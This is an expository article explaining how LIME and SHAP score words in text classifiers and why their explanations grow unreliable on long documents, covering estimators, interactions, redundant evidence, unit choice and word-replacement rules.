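# Why LIME and SHAP Explanations Become Unreliable on Long Text

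## How LIME and SHAP score the words of a text

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a document, such as "negative" to a review or "spam" to an email. The model bases the label on a number, usually the probability it gives to that label. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two popular methods for explaining a single decision by the model. Both make many copies of the document with some words removed, run the model on each copy, and use the changes in probability to calculate how much each word mattered.

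People usually use LIME and SHAP when they have to explain which words in a long document decided its label. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) applied LIME to court documents that a classifier had labelled, and kept the five words in each document that contributed most to the positive label. Simpler word-count models had already picked out many of the same words. For one precedent, though, the list included "2015" and "magistratura" (judiciary), neither of which appears in the precedent's own statement. A lawyer who sees such a list can question why a year should count as evidence.

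A scored list of this kind is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each part of an input a number for its effect on the model's output. A *unit* is the piece of text that receives one score, which can be a token (the word or fragment of a word that a language model processes), a whole word, a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph. Some explanations have no scores. A *rationale* is a passage from the input that a method offers as the basis of the model's decision, and a *counterfactual edit* is a small, readable change to the text that changes the decision.

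LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP need only a model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted this because many of the best classifiers were not interpretable and because a tool that treats the model as a black box will also work on future classifiers. Such a tool also works on a model offered through a vendor's interface, where users cannot access the weights.

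Their own example shows how such a tool can reveal a flaw that accuracy misses. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Ten years later, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still attributes LIME's popularity to its ability to work with any model and its speed compared with exact SHAP, despite well-documented differences between repeated runs.

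### The LIME algorithm for text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the procedure as the public software runs it. For one document and one label it goes like this:

1. List the *distinct words* of the document, counting each word once however often it occurs. Call their number $d$.
2. Draw a number $s$ uniformly at random from 1 to $d$, then choose $s$ of the distinct words at random.
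3. Delete every occurrence of the chosen words. If "good" occurs ten times and the draw picks it, all ten go. The result is an *altered copy*. Record it as a row of ones and zeros, $z_i$, with a 1 for each distinct word still present.
4. Run the model on the altered copy and record its output, $y_i$.
5. Give the copy a weight, $\pi_i$, that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $n$ copies, then fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros.
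7. Report the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The linear model in step 6 is the *surrogate model*. It stands in for the classifier in the neighbourhood of this one document, and its coefficients are the explanation. LIME finds them by weighted ridge regression:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\bigl(y_i-\beta^{\top}z_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

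Each row $z_i$ starts with an extra 1 so that $\beta$ can include an intercept. The sum measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to nearer copies. The last term is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero to prevent extreme values. A coefficient of 0.2 for "refund" means roughly that, among the altered copies and with the other words held equal, the probability was 0.2 higher when "refund" was present.

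LIME's documentation gives defaults of 5,000 altered copies and ten reported words. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the default penalty, $\lambda = 1$, has little effect for a document of a few dozen distinct words, because the sum over 5,000 copies is so much larger. LIME selects the words to report in a separate step. Ribeiro and colleagues selected them with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the surrogate on only those words. The current software adds words to the surrogate one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights.

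Nearly all the computing time goes to running the model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a neural network for images, took around ten minutes. They also acknowledged two weaknesses. The presence or absence of words may not be enough to express what the model is doing, and if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the document, there may be no linear surrogate that describes it faithfully.

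In step 2, $s$ is uniform between 1 and $d$, so the average altered copy lacks about half of the distinct words. For a contract with 300 distinct words, that means about 150 are removed everywhere they occur. The result is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike those in the model's training data. How much it differs from them depends on the *replacement rule*, meaning what the method puts where a unit used to be: nothing, a mask token (a placeholder that some language models know from training), a blocked attention position, or new words. By default, LIME removes words from text without replacing them.

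### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley gave a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players when some players are worth more in certain company. For text, the players are the units and the winnings are the model's output. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ units in the document, and let $v(S)$ be the output on an altered copy that keeps only the units in the subset $S$. The *Shapley value* of unit $i$ is

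$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the output when unit $i$ is added to the subset $S$. The formula averages that change over every subset of the other units. The fractions in front give each subset size equal weight, so the single empty subset counts as much as all the subsets of size five together. *TextGenSHAP* (2023), which applies the method to long documents, describes the same calculation more simply. The tokens are added one by one in a random order, and the score of token $i$ is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over all orders.

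Take a review that consists of the two words "not good", and suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that the review is positive (the numbers are invented):

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" alone | 0.3 |
| "good" alone | 0.9 |
| both | 0.1 |

There are two orders in which the words can arrive. If "not" comes first, it moves the output from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of −0.2. If it comes second, it moves the output from 0.9 to 0.1, a change of −0.8. The average is −0.5. "Good" brings +0.4 when it comes first and −0.2 when it comes second, which averages to +0.1. The two values add up to −0.4, and that is the output for the whole review minus the output for no words at all, 0.1 − 0.5. (The +0.1 hides the fact that "good" changes sign in the company of "not".)

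SHAP scores are guaranteed to add up in this way, a property that Lundberg and Lee (2017) call local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Simpler methods, such as leave-one-out scoring, which deletes one word at a time from the full text, lack this guarantee. Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and "good" a score of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the total of −1.0 doesn't match any change in the model's output.

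Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, use the term additive feature attribution for methods, including LIME, that explain a decision as a base value plus one number per feature. They proved that among these methods, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, give zero to features absent from the input, and meet a condition called consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. LIME's usual weights and penalty do not produce the Shapley values, so LIME breaks local accuracy, consistency or both.

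This theorem singles out one answer once $v$ is fixed, but fixing $v$ requires deciding what the output "without" a word means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe that decision as often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based explanation, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For text, SHAP by default replaces a missing token with the model's own mask token, or with "..." if the model has none. SHAP therefore usually scores tokens at particular places in the text, whereas LIME by default gives each distinct word one score wherever it appears, so the two methods' scores for the same document measure slightly different things even before any sampling begins.

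The guarantee that the scores add up also requires a model that gives the same output for the same input, which a language model that samples its answers does not. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain in *llmSHAP* that when the scores of all units are added, the output for each partial subset appears with a plus sign in some places and a minus sign in others. These terms cancel only if the model answered identically each time. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the sum, but the scores still depend on which answer the model happened to sample first.

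### Three estimators

A document with $M$ units has $2^M$ subsets, so evaluating all of them would take about a million model calls for 20 units and a 91-digit number of calls for 300. Every practical explanation of a long text therefore works within a *budget*, the number of model calls allowed for one explanation, and SHAP has to estimate the Shapley values from the subsets it can evaluate within that budget. Three of the estimators in the SHAP software library matter for text. They use the budget differently and make different kinds of errors.

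The Kernel estimator is the closest relative of LIME. Lundberg and Lee asked whether LIME's regression could be made to return Shapley values, and found that it does if one drops the penalty and gives each altered copy the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

SHAP gives infinite weight to the full document and the empty one, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Among the other copies, it gives the most weight to those that keep almost all or almost none of the words, whereas LIME favours only copies near the original. For the "not good" review, matching the model on the full and empty texts requires a base value of 0.5 and scores that sum to −0.4. The single-word copies, taken alone, would give "not" a score of −0.2 and "good" a score of +0.4, which sum to +0.2. Least squares splits the difference of 0.6 evenly, lowering each score by 0.3, to −0.5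 for "not" and +0.1 for "good".

The regression uses every subset of a two-word text, but only a tiny sample of the subsets of a 300-word text. According to SHAP's documentation, the Kernel estimator makes $2M + 2048$ calls by default for $M$ units, or 2,648 for 300 units, so a long document gets only a few more copies than a short one. Since version 0.47, the estimator also keeps just ten features by default, so at least 290 units in a 300-unit document score exactly zero. A reader who doesn't know about this setting may mistake those zeros for a finding about the model.

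The Permutation estimator draws a random order of the units, starts from the full text, and switches the units off one at a time until none is left. It then switches them back on one at a time in the same order, according to the manual of *permshap*, an R implementation. Each unit is therefore measured twice, once with only the units after it in the order switched on and once with only those before it. According to SHAP's documentation, one cycle takes $2(M+1)$ model calls for $M$ units, which is 602 calls for 300 units and 6,020 for ten cycles. The scores sum to the right total after any number of complete cycles, because each pass runs between the full text and the empty one.

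A single cycle gives the exact Shapley values if words interact only in pairs, as "not" and "good" do. Whatever the order of the words, the cycle measures the effect of "not" once with "good" present and once with it absent, so the estimator splits the pair's joint effect evenly, as the Shapley formula requires. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves this exactness for the Permutation estimator and for a version of the Kernel estimator that samples each subset together with its complement. If an effect appears only when three words are all present, however, one cycle divides it between the first and last of them in the order and gives the middle one nothing, although each should get a third. Averaging over many random orders corrects this, but each order takes 602 calls. Long sentences are full of conditions, exceptions and negations that involve several words, so there is little reason to expect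 words to interact only in pairs.

The Partition estimator avoids scoring every unit separately from the start. It arranges the tokens in a tree: neighbouring tokens join into small groups, neighbouring groups into larger ones, and so on up to the whole document. The estimator then works from the top down. Suppose the top of the tree divides a document into a front half $A$ and a back half $B$. Four model calls (neither half, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, both) are enough to compute a Shapley value for each half, just as in the "not good" table. To go further into $A$, the estimator divides it in two and repeats the calculation once with all of $B$ present and once with all of $B$ absent, and averages the results. It never tries $A$'s words against half of $B$. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a paper on images that sets out the recursion in full, write it as

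$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

Here $T$ is the group being examined, $T_1$ is the part of it that contains unit $i$, $T_2$ is the other part, and $Q$ is the text already present around them. The results are *Owen values*, a variant of Shapley values for players grouped into teams. The values of a team's members add up to the team's own Shapley value, as *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains. Owen and Shapley values are the same for a linear model. For other models they can differ, and the explanation then depends on the choice of tree.

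The tree greatly reduces the number of model calls, though perhaps not by enough. Each split multiplies the cases to examine by four, because each of the two parts must be tested with the other present and absent. A balanced tree over 512 tokens is nine levels deep, and $4^9$ is 262,144, the square of 512. This matches the quadratic growth that SHAP's documentation gives for the exact calculation. Few people will run that many model calls for one explanation, so the estimator limits the number of calls and chooses which groups to split. As Rashid and colleagues describe the method, it always splits the group with the highest total score next. When it reaches the limit, the tokens in each unsplit group share that group's score equally.

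Readers can easily mistake equal sharing for a finding about the model. Suppose the budget ends at a 40-token sentence with a total score of +0.2. Each token then shows +0.005, and the sentence appears as a uniformly pale band of colour, even though the model may have relied on a single word. SHAP's documentation notebook *Partition explainer* defends the sharing for text and images, where it makes sense to credit a contiguous chunk of the input. It adds that the Permutation estimator reaches the same answer if it follows the same tree and has unlimited calls, so the choice between the two depends on how each behaves when calls are limited. Many users never make that choice. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* tutorial, the general command for explaining a text classifier selects the Partition estimator automatically.

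### Where LIME provably finds the right words

LIME has no theorem like Lundberg and Lee's to support it, and for several years nobody had shown that its text version gives sensible answers even when the right answer is obvious. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that it does for two classes of simple model. They proved that, given enough altered copies of the text, LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values. They then derived a formula for those values and applied it to these models, whose inner workings are easy to inspect.

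The simplest such model outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. LIME's coefficients correctly settle at 1 for that word and 0 for every other. Other models output 1 only if several given words are all present. LIME gives those words large coefficients, and the coefficients of the remaining words shrink towards zero as the number of distinct words grows. If all copies are weighted equally and the document has many distinct words, the formula gives each required word about 1 when there is one, 0.5 when there are two and 0.3 when there are three. The Shapley values would be 1, 0.5 and 0.33, so the two methods nearly agree on these models, although they are derived quite differently.

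The formula also makes the explanation of a sum of two models equal to the sum of their explanations. It therefore applies to small decision trees, which can be written as sums and differences of tests for whether certain words are present. One example tree outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Under the same simplifying conditions, "food" should receive about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each. This ordering makes sense because "food" is enough by itself to produce a 1, while the other two words must appear together. In 100 runs of LIME at its default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients matched those predicted by the full formula with the default weights.

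They also analyzed linear models that read a document through TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare in the collection. LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient for that word and the word's TF-IDF value. The factor of 1.36 is the same for every word, so it does not change their ranking. The derivation assumes equal weights for all copies, but results with the default settings again matched it closely, here on a document with 29 distinct words.

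These results show that the basic method of deleting words and fitting a line can work, so a flaw in that method alone does not explain LIME's errors on long documents. However, the results have clear limits. The proofs leave out the step that selects which words to report, and they need a large number of altered copies relative to the number of distinct words. The documents in the experiments were short. The models also respond only to which words are present and how often, so broken grammar after a deletion has no effect on their output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extends the analysis to a simple classifier built on attention, the mechanism modern language models use to weigh the tokens of a text against each other. Its formula assumes that no word repeats, but it came very close to LIME's default output on a negative review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words.

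Mardaoui and Garreau established a form of *faithfulness*, the extent to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on. They could prove it because they chose models whose workings were known beforehand. Nobody has that knowledge of a large neural network, so people who use these methods on one need indirect tests. The most common is the *deletion test*, which removes the top-scored units and measures how far the model's confidence falls. People also check *stability*, the extent to which an explanation stays the same when the run, the settings or harmless wording change. An explanation can be stable but unfaithful, for instance when a method makes the same mistake on every run.

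## Choosing the pieces of text to score

Before LIME or SHAP removes anything, someone has to decide what counts as one unit of text. This choice changes the scores and limits what they can express. SHAP usually scores the model's own tokens, so a rare word such as "cystoscopy" may receive several scores, one for each fragment. LIME scores distinct words. Users can also make either tool score phrases, sentences or paragraphs, and *CafGa* (2025) describes an interface for choosing the groupings. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) mainly scores whole words, then repeats the scoring on tokens to check whether whole words give a less faithful account of a model that works on fragments.

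### What one score for "good" leaves out

In the invented review "not good", adding "good" to "not" lowers the model's output from 0.3 to 0.1, making the model less likely to call the review positive. SHAP still gives "good" a score of +0.1, because the Shapley value averages this −0.2 change with the +0.4 that "good" adds on its own, even though the review never uses it on its own. Most readers would wrongly conclude from the positive score that "good" made the model more likely to call the review positive.

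The effects of the two words are not additive. On its own, "not" lowers the output by 0.2 and "good" raises it by 0.4, so adding them would give the review 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, but it gets 0.1. The difference of −0.6 is an *interaction*, an effect that belongs to the pair and to neither word alone. A list with one number per word cannot show it separately, so the Shapley formula gives half to each word, which makes the score for "not" −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 and the score for "good" +0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. More generally, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that a reader of such scores cannot tell whether a large one comes from the word itself or from its interaction with its neighbours.

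Such interactions are common in ordinary sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. A reader could take this for a mistake by the model, even though the model has handled the double negative correctly. LIME also gives each distinct word a single score, so if a medical note contains both "reports pain" and "denies pain", one score for "pain" has to cover both.

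### Ten passages that share the credit

In a long document, the parts that interact can be pages apart. Two patterns matter most. Evidence is *redundant* if any one of several passages is enough for the decision, as when a customer states the same complaint ten times. It is *joint* if the decision needs all of them, as when a claim qualifies only if it meets ten conditions, each in its own paragraph. Suppose that the output is 1 when the evidence suffices and 0 when it does not:

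| | Any one of ten passages is enough | All ten passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output after deleting one passage | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deletions needed to change the decision | 10 | 1 |

A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that passage is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the passages. If any one of the ten passages is enough, the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other nine change nothing. Each passage comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each scores 0.1. If all ten are needed, only the last one added changes the output. Each passage comes last in a tenth of the orders, so each again scores 0.1. With $k$ passages, each scores $1/k$ in both cases.

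More computation will not distinguish the two cases, because any method that treats interchangeable passages alike, and whose scores add up to the change in the output, must give each of the ten passages 0.1 in both. LIME comes close to the same result if it weights all altered copies equally, because deleting words at random is then nearly the mirror image of keeping them at random. But a lawyer who wants to know whether the decision would stay the same without one disputed paragraph needs to know which case applies.

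Leave-one-out does separate the patterns here, but it gives redundant evidence scores of zero, just as if the document contained no evidence. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a credit file that records the same missed payment twice. Removing either record leaves the information in the other, so both score zero even though the missed payment is informative. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two fully redundant players get Shapley values of 1/2 each, so a positive score does not show that a player contributed anything the other lacked. Comparing the two kinds of score helps in clear cases like the table above, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* cautions that the sign of the difference does not by itself identify redundant or joint evidence.

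Long documents often establish the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions about long PDFs from a benchmark that marks where each answer is, then used a language model to search the rest of each document for other places that establish the same fact. They found at least one for 19.5% of the 154 questions in their main sample. Two human reviewers found that the model had missed some copies, so the true share may be nearer a third. For financial reports, the figure was 14 out of 26 questions across the main sample and an earlier pilot.

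They then gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the fact, and masked parts of the text. When they masked only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every copy they knew of, 20% to 53% stayed correct. Each model supplied only 25 to 32 previously correct answers, but the gap is large in all four. Someone who tested only the marked passage would usually have concluded correctly that the model did not need it, but might also have concluded, often wrongly, that the model did not use the fact.

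Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which, like LIME, fits a sparse linear model to outputs on altered copies of the text. When the document repeated the fact, the marked passage received about a third of the score it received when the fact appeared once, and its average rank fell from about 3rd to 13th. All the statements of the fact together received roughly the score that a single statement would have, so repeating a fact can lower the rank of each statement.

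### Scoring pairs and larger groups

One remedy is to give interactions scores of their own. The *Shapley interaction index* does this for a pair of units $i$ and $j$ in a document with $M$ units:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket measures how far the effect of adding both units differs from the sum of their separate effects, and the formula averages this over the subsets of the other units. "Not good" has no other units, so the index is just the bracket, 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.6. For ten redundant passages, a pair interacts only when the other eight are all absent. The bracket is then −1 and its weight is 1/9, so every pair scores −0.11. For ten joint passages, a pair interacts only when the other eight are all present, and every pair scores +0.11, so the sign of the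 index distinguishes the two cases, which ordinary Shapley values could not do.

However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of pieces. Ten passages form 45 pairs and 300 words form 44,850, and each pair needs its own average over subsets. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore limited their test on English to sentences of at most 14 tokens, for which they could calculate the indices exactly.

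They also found that the results depend heavily on the replacement rule. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so they knew which symbols had to interact. In one language, a string is valid only if its first two symbols match. The Shapley interaction index ranked that pair first in every string when the replacements came from other strings in the data, but not when they were zeros. For English, they tested RoBERTa, a language model further trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, and the index did best with zeros. No method scored above 0.76 for agreement with the grammatical structure of the sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. RoBERTa may not rely on that structure, so a low score does not necessarily mean the method is wrong. Success on the artificial languages did not show which method and replacement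 rule to choose for English.

For short texts, scoring single units and pairs may be enough. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, divided short user requests into at most eight units and ran a classifier on every subset, which took at most 256 altered copies per request. A formula with one term per unit and one per pair accounted for a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in the output. The classifier's confidence did not show whether the evidence was redundant. It gave a probability of 0.9999 to its decision on a Portuguese sentence asking for notifications about calendar events, and removing any single word left that decision unchanged. Another decision, with a probability of 0.997, rested almost entirely on one word.

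Brom also planted invented words in training data, including two interchangeable words that signaled the same label. The Shapley interaction index identified this redundancy with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. HEDGE, which builds a hierarchy of word groups from their interactions, scored 0.89. Another planted pair was meant to determine a label only when the words appeared together, but the classifier learned to respond to each word alone too. The experiment therefore supports using these tools only to detect redundant evidence.

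Longer documents require a way to find the important groups without listing every possible group. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, uses an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover garbled messages, to choose its altered copies. It then uses the outputs to identify which groups of units matter. SPEX handles about 1,000 units, while earlier interaction methods were limited to about 20. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its highest-ranked three-sentence group matched exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

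SPEX assumes that a small number of groups account for nearly all of the model's behaviour, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. Ten interchangeable passages are a hard case, because SPEX uses a Fourier transform over subsets, which spreads their effect evenly over 1,023 groups. The published settings also imply about 27,000 model calls for 128 sentences, compared with 2,304 for SHAP's Kernel estimator at its default. People then have to read a list of groups, which is slower than looking at coloured words.

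### Subsets that follow the grammar

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) keeps one score per word but changes which subsets count towards it. It chooses them using the sentence's *dependency tree*, which links each word to the word it depends on. The main verb is usually at the top, the words that depend directly on it are one level down, and so on. A subset can include a word only if it also includes every word on the levels above. The subsets used to score a word contain no words from below that word's level. The score is the plain average of the word's effect over the allowed subsets.

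In the tree for "not good", "good" is at the top and "not" depends on it. SyntaxShap can add "good" only to the empty text, so "good" scores +0.4. It can add "not" to the empty text or to "good", so "not" scores the average of −0.2 and −0.8, which is −0.5. The two scores sum to −0.1, but the output changes by −0.4. SyntaxShap therefore does not have local accuracy, SHAP's guarantee that the scores sum to the change in output (the paper calls it efficiency). It also guarantees equal scores for words with equal effects only when they are on the same level of the tree. In this example, the restriction makes the explanation worse, because the score for "good" no longer reflects the effect of "not" at all.

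Amara and colleagues tested the method on language models that predict the next word of a sentence. They kept the half of the words with the highest scores and measured how much the probabilities of the ten likeliest next words changed. A smaller change means a better explanation. On a set of general factual statements, the results were:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.572 |
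| LIME | 0.689 | 0.590 |
| SHAP, Partition estimator | 0.708 | 0.546 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.786 | 0.283 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |

SyntaxShap ranked first on Mistral 7B, the larger and newer model, but trailed both leave-one-out and the sampled Shapley values on GPT-2. The two other datasets showed the same pattern. Oddly, leave-one-out and the sampled Shapley values, the two best methods on GPT-2, did worse than random scores on Mistral, so it is hard to treat SyntaxShap's lead there as settled.

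A smaller experiment used 22 sentences in which Mistral ignored a negation, for instance by completing "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap still ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. Amara and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning differs from what people expect, but the experiment cannot rule out that SyntaxShap overrated the negation.

All the sentences had between 5 and 15 tokens. For longer texts, Amara and colleagues suggest running the method on each sentence separately, though they acknowledge that this may lose the relations between sentences. The method therefore offers little help with ten passages scattered over a report. It also depends on a parser, which is less accurate on languages other than English.

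### Function words at the top of the list

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) took 467 hospital discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones and trained a classifier to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. The summaries ran from a few hundred tokens to over a thousand. In the second of three demonstrations, they ran LIME on 20 summaries and collected the ten highest-scored words from each. The most common words included "no", "and" and "Your", along with numbers and underscores.

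Miok and colleagues then filtered out symbols, numbers and stop words (very common words such as "and" or "the"). The most frequent words now included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) and "ureteral", a list that a doctor can make sense of. But they warn that filtering can discard words that matter only as part of a longer expression. For example, removing "no" turns "no pain" into "pain", the opposite finding. They suggest finding multi-word expressions and medical terms before removing stop words.

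Filtering is also risky because it changes what the reader sees but not the classifier. If the classifier relied on underscores or numbers, the unfiltered list was more useful, just as "Posting" was the most useful word in the newsgroup example. Miok and colleagues attribute the high scores of such words to their frequency and position, but they do not test this in the demonstration. Counting across documents also favours common words, since "no" can appear in all 20 lists but "ureteral" can appear only in the lists for summaries that mention it.

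### Sentences instead of tokens

Longer units avoid some of these problems. A sentence keeps "no" next to "pain", and a page has far fewer sentences than words. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) made an early systematic comparison of token and sentence scores. It applied SHAP to four classifiers from the BERT and RoBERTa families, using up to 1,000 texts from each dataset of film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. The researchers computed both kinds of score ten times for each text and measured how much the top-scoring quarter of units overlapped between runs. The overlap was higher for sentences in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 12 to 67 percentage points.

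Part of that advantage comes from the number of model calls they allowed, which was 2,048 plus two per unit. A text of 11 sentences has 2,048 subsets of sentences, so SHAP can evaluate every subset of a text with 11 or fewer sentences, and there is no sampling to make runs differ. This is still a benefit for a user who can make only a limited number of model calls.

The other comparisons gave more mixed results. Zafar and colleagues trained each classifier twice from different random starting weights and compared the two versions' explanations. Sentence explanations agreed more closely than token explanations in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but token explanations agreed more closely on the Wikipedia articles for all four models. Two versions of a model can reach the same label for different reasons, so disagreement between their explanations does not prove that either is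 wrong.

Zafar and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label texts with about 10% of the text highlighted according to the scores. On film reviews, accuracy was highest without highlights, at 87%, compared with 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. On Wikipedia articles, where the task was to recognise promotional writing, accuracy was 62% without highlights, 65% with highlighted sentences and 61% with highlighted tokens. They describe the advantage of sentences over tokens as significant, but the direct comparisons gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.10, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons.

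Later work has mostly adopted sentences, sometimes with little testing. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a sentence-level version of LIME as a comparison, on the grounds that removing single tokens damages the syntax and adds noise. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares words with sentences on 20 conversations with a language model. Sentences did better for two methods that use attention weights. These weights tend to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens, so a single function word can dominate the score of a small unit. Another method needed so many more model runs with words that using them was impractical. These methods do not score words by deleting them one subset at a time, so the findings may not carry over to LIME and SHAP.

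We can score a sentence directly by removing it whole, or score its tokens and combine the results, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose any one of three words is enough to produce a decision, and two of them are in sentence A and one is in sentence B. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding up the words gives A 2/3 and B 1/3. Removing whole sentences gives each sentence 1/2, because either is enough. Both calculations are exact, so the difference is not due to estimation error.

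When scores are estimated by sampling, scoring whole sentences directly has a practical advantage, because Zafar and colleagues found that adding up token scores often gave sentence scores that varied more between runs than the token scores did. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also removes whole sentences, for efficiency, when a method works by altering the text. For other methods, it averages token scores. Averaging dilutes the effect of a single decisive word. If one token in a 20-token sentence scores +0.2 and the rest score zero, the average is +0.01.

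Larger units make the explanation less precise. A sentence such as "The food was excellent but the service was appalling" may score close to zero because its halves cancel, which makes it look the same as a sentence with no opinion. A high score for a 40-word sentence doesn't show which words mattered, and readers will tend to assume the sensible ones did. In the Brazilian court rulings, LIME's word list revealed the year "2015" as a reason for the label. A sentence-level explanation might have highlighted a sentence of legal argument that happened to contain the year, and a lawyer would have had no reason to question it.

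Phrases are a compromise between words and sentences. When "not good" is scored as one unit, it gets −0.4, the full change in the output, and the misleading +0.1 disappears. "Chronic kidney disease" likewise gets one score instead of a score split across three words. But someone has to identify the phrases first, and a 300-word document still has far more phrases than sentences. Some methods therefore score paragraphs first and divide only the highest-scoring ones. Larger units also don't solve the problem of the ten passages. If a report states the same fact in ten sentences, each sentence still gets a score of 0.1.

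## Replacing the removed words

After choosing the units, the user chooses a rule for replacing the removed ones. LIME deletes words by default, while SHAP usually puts mask tokens in their place. In both cases, the model's outputs on texts that nobody wrote determine the scores.

### Broken grammar and changed meaning

Take the sentence "Refunds are not available unless the product arrives damaged." It has nine distinct words, including a negation and a condition. Deleting words can produce these copies:

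| Deleted words | Altered copy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "are", "the" | Refunds not available unless product arrives damaged. | Clipped grammar, same meaning |
| "unless" | Refunds are not available the product arrives damaged. | Broken grammar |
| "Refunds", "available", "the", "product" | are not unless arrives damaged. | Broken grammar, no clear meaning |
| "unless" and everything after it | Refunds are not available. | Good grammar, exception lost |
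| "not" | Refunds are available unless the product arrives damaged. | Good grammar, opposite meaning |

LIME deletes about half the words on average, so most of its copies of this sentence have broken grammar. The word "not" is missing from about 56% of all copies, usually along with several other words, and only about 62 of 5,000 copies would be missing "not" alone.

Broken grammar and changed meaning need different remedies. A copy with broken grammar is out of distribution, so the model's output may be arbitrary. Using a better replacement rule or training the model on such copies can help. But "Refunds are available unless the product arrives damaged" is an ordinary sentence that the model may handle well, in which case its output is correct for a text that means the opposite of the original.

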